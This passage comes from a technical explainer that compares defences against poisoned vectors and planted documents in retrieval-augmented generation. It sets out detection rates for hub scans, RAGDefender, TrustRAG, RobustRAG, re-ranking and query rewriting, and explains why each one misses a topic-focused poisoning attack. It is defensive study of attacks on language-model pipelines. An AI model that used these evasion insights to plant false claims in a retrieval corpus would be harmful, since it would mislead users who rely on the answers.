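On clean collections of 100,000 vectors, the scan removed 0.079% to 0.132%, or about 80 to 130 genuine records. In the October tests, searches after the scan returned about 95% of the original top ten results. With an HNSW index, the probe searches took 2 to 6 seconds.

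The last column shows the scan's main weakness. In that test, the attacker had no copy of the collection and planted vectors at the centres of public question sets instead. The scan uses stored passages as probes, and these occupy somewhat different regions from questions, so few probes came near the planted vectors. Using logged queries as probes would probably help, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

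Another filter tested in the same study, SeCon-RAG, removes vectors that lie too close to a cluster centre. It had the same weakness, flagging 98.3% of the planted vectors when the attacker had copied the collection but 13.5% when the attacker had used public questions.

### Cisco's scanner

The open-source scanner that Chang and colleagues announced works with Faiss, Pinecone, Qdrant and Weaviate. It queries the index with a mixture of cluster centres, random stored items and, if the operator has them, real queries. It gives more weight to items that rank near the top, then combines several signals:

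- how far an item's count lies above the median, measured in a way that a few extreme hubs cannot distort
- whether the queries that return it come from many unrelated clusters
- whether it still comes back after small random changes to the queries
- whether the collection contains near-copies of it

The scanner's technical report, *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, evaluated it on two image collections and one of financial texts, each with about 5,000 items and 5 or 10 planted hubs. On the image collections, nine of the ten hubs were among the ten highest-scoring items, and the top 20 contained all ten hubs along with ten harmless items.

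Hubs aimed at a single topic were harder to find. The report's test collection contained ten of them, along with 15 harmless items that came back for all kinds of queries. The harmless items took the top ten places in the ranking, so a review of those places found none of the planted hubs. A scan using only queries on the attacked topic found all ten hubs. An operator therefore has to scan topic by topic, starting with those where a false answer would do the most harm.

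The report also describes a scan of a million web passages with no planted items. All of them scored below 10, whereas the planted hubs had scored 13 to 17. But those hubs came from the collections of 5,000, so the comparison does not show what a hub would score among a million passages. The scan was also too small to return most of the passages, because 10,000 queries with 20 results each can return at most 200,000 different ones, so at least 800,000 had a count of zero.

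The attacker in these tests did not take the scanner into account, and the report does not establish how well the scanner would work against one who did. No one seems to have evaluated the scanner independently yet.

### Forty documents in two million

Chen and colleagues ran two hub scans against their topic attack in the collection of 2 million documents. One counted how often each document appeared in the top 20 for sampled queries. The other counted the links pointing to each document in the bottom layer of the HNSW graph. They set both thresholds on genuine documents, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Neither scan flagged any of the planted documents, even when they changed k and the thresholds.

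The actual false-alarm rates were 0.706% for the first scan and about 0.95% for the second. At the first rate, a collection of 2 million documents would produce 14,120 false alarms. A reviewer spending one minute on each would need 235 hours, or nearly six working weeks.

Even if a better detector flagged all 40 planted documents and raised the same number of false alarms, only 40 of the 14,160 flagged documents would be planted, or one in 354. For half the flagged documents to be planted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.002%.

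The calculation looks much better for planted vectors because there are so many of them. An attacker planting 1% of the collection would add 20,000 vectors. If Li and colleagues' scan caught nearly all of them and kept its false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, it would also remove roughly 2,000 genuine records, so about nine in ten removals would be correct.

The hub scans missed the 40 planted documents because none of them is a hub in the whole collection, although two are called hubs in the attack. If one document in a thousand concerns the attacked topic and the scan sends 10,000 random probes, about ten probes will be on that topic, and each planted document fits only some of those. Genuine documents retrieved for many subjects will have higher counts. A scan of the attacked topic alone might do better, but Chen and colleagues do not report one. Most of the planted documents each serve a different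 group of questions, so any single document may not stand out even in that scan.

### Filtering the retrieved results

A filter on the retrieved passages has far fewer passages to examine than a filter on the whole index. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which relies on planted passages for the same question being nearly identical. In their data, the average cosine similarity was 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between genuine ones.

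For simple factual questions, RAGDefender splits the retrieved passages into two groups by similarity. It then finds the five terms that matter most across the passages and counts how many passages contain more than half of them. If most do, it treats the larger group as planted; otherwise it treats the smaller one as planted. The size of that group determines how many passages the filter removes, starting with those most similar to the others.

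With four planted passages for each genuine one, the filter cut the attack's success rate against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. It took about 0.8 seconds per run and needed no extra calls to a language model. When the attacker made the planted passages less alike, the attack succeeded 15% of the time with the filter and 97% without it.

Chen and colleagues applied RAGDefender to the top five results in their own attack and found that it did more harm than good.

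| Planted passages in the top five | Planted passages removed | Genuine passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| One, from a set of 40 | 21.29% | 63.27% |
| One, from a set of 60 | 23.88% | 60.63% |

The filter did worse than chance, since discarding passages at random would have removed planted and genuine ones at the same rate. The two papers probably disagree because their genuine passages differ. In Kim and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, the genuine results for each question were one correct passage and four irrelevant ones, which had little in common. In a collection of 2 million, the five best results are usually all on topic and share their main terms. RAGDefender then treats the larger group as planted, and discarding four passages out of five would give roughly the 79% in the first row. If a single planted passage appears among four similar genuine ones, the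 filter keeps the planted one because it differs from the rest.

*GuardRAG* (2026) also looks for planted passages that cluster more tightly than genuine ones, but it first retrieves more results than it needs. The extra results matter when planted items fill most of the list. Li and colleagues tested TrustRAG, which splits the top ten results into two groups and removes the denser one. When the attacker had copied the collection, TrustRAG flagged 73.7% of the planted vectors but left the language model only one to three genuine passages.

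RobustRAG has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that a few planted passages cannot decide the result. Its guarantee holds only while planted passages are a minority of those retrieved. In Chen and colleagues' attack on 500,000 documents, planted passages filled all five retrieved places for 35.4% of questions. Kim and colleagues found RobustRAG slow, at an average of 9.6 seconds per run.

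### Re-ranking and rewriting the query

Chen and colleagues tested two more defences with 40 planted documents. One was the re-ranking step described earlier, and the other rephrased each question before the search. Each cell gives the retrieval success rate, then the answer success rate.

| Collection | No defence | Re-ranking | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 88.7%, 41.3% | 86.5%, 37.6% | 89.2%, 40.0% |
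| 1 million | 78.1%, 32.8% | 73.8%, 28.1% | 74.0%, 34.0% |
| 2 million | 72.5%, 29.5% | 72.1%, 26.7% | 72.9%, 29.6% |

Re-ranking cut the attack success rate by 2.8 to 4.8 percentage points for answers and by at most 4.3 points for retrieval. Rewriting cut the retrieval success rate by 1.1 points on average and left the average answer success rate at 34.5%.

Query rewriting is meant to counter attacks that depend on a question's exact words. *DenialRAG* describes the purpose of rewriting as reducing the overlap between the query and the planted passage. Chen and colleagues' documents cover many phrasings of many questions on their topic, so they match a rewritten question too. Re-ranking fails for a similar reason, because the second model scores passages by their relevance to the question and these passages are relevant.

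A re-ranking model reads the text, so it might be better at rejecting planted items, such as an advertisement retrieved for a question about apple pie, but it can only choose from the candidates that the search supplies. In the October tests by Li and colleagues, planted items still succeeded against more than 80% of questions at the largest number of candidates tried.

### What the planted documents have in common

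The filters that failed against the topic attack each look for unlikely wording, too many neighbours, near-copies, or a poor match with the question. The planted documents have none of these traits, because the attacker chose versions of ordinary prose that fitted questions a language model had written about the topic. The problem with them is the claim they make, and a vector does not record whether a claim is true.

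The operator can still use the source filter described earlier to restrict sensitive questions to sources that staff have approved. Users then lose any useful information in the other sources.

In collections that have to stay open, repeated claims may help reveal planted documents. All 40 documents credit the same product with the same benefit, and none of the defences that Chen and colleagues tested checks for this repetition across the collection. An operator could list product names that appear in dozens of recent documents but in hardly any older ones, and have someone check the claims against a trusted source. A genuine product launch would produce the same pattern, so the list alone can't show that a claim was planted.
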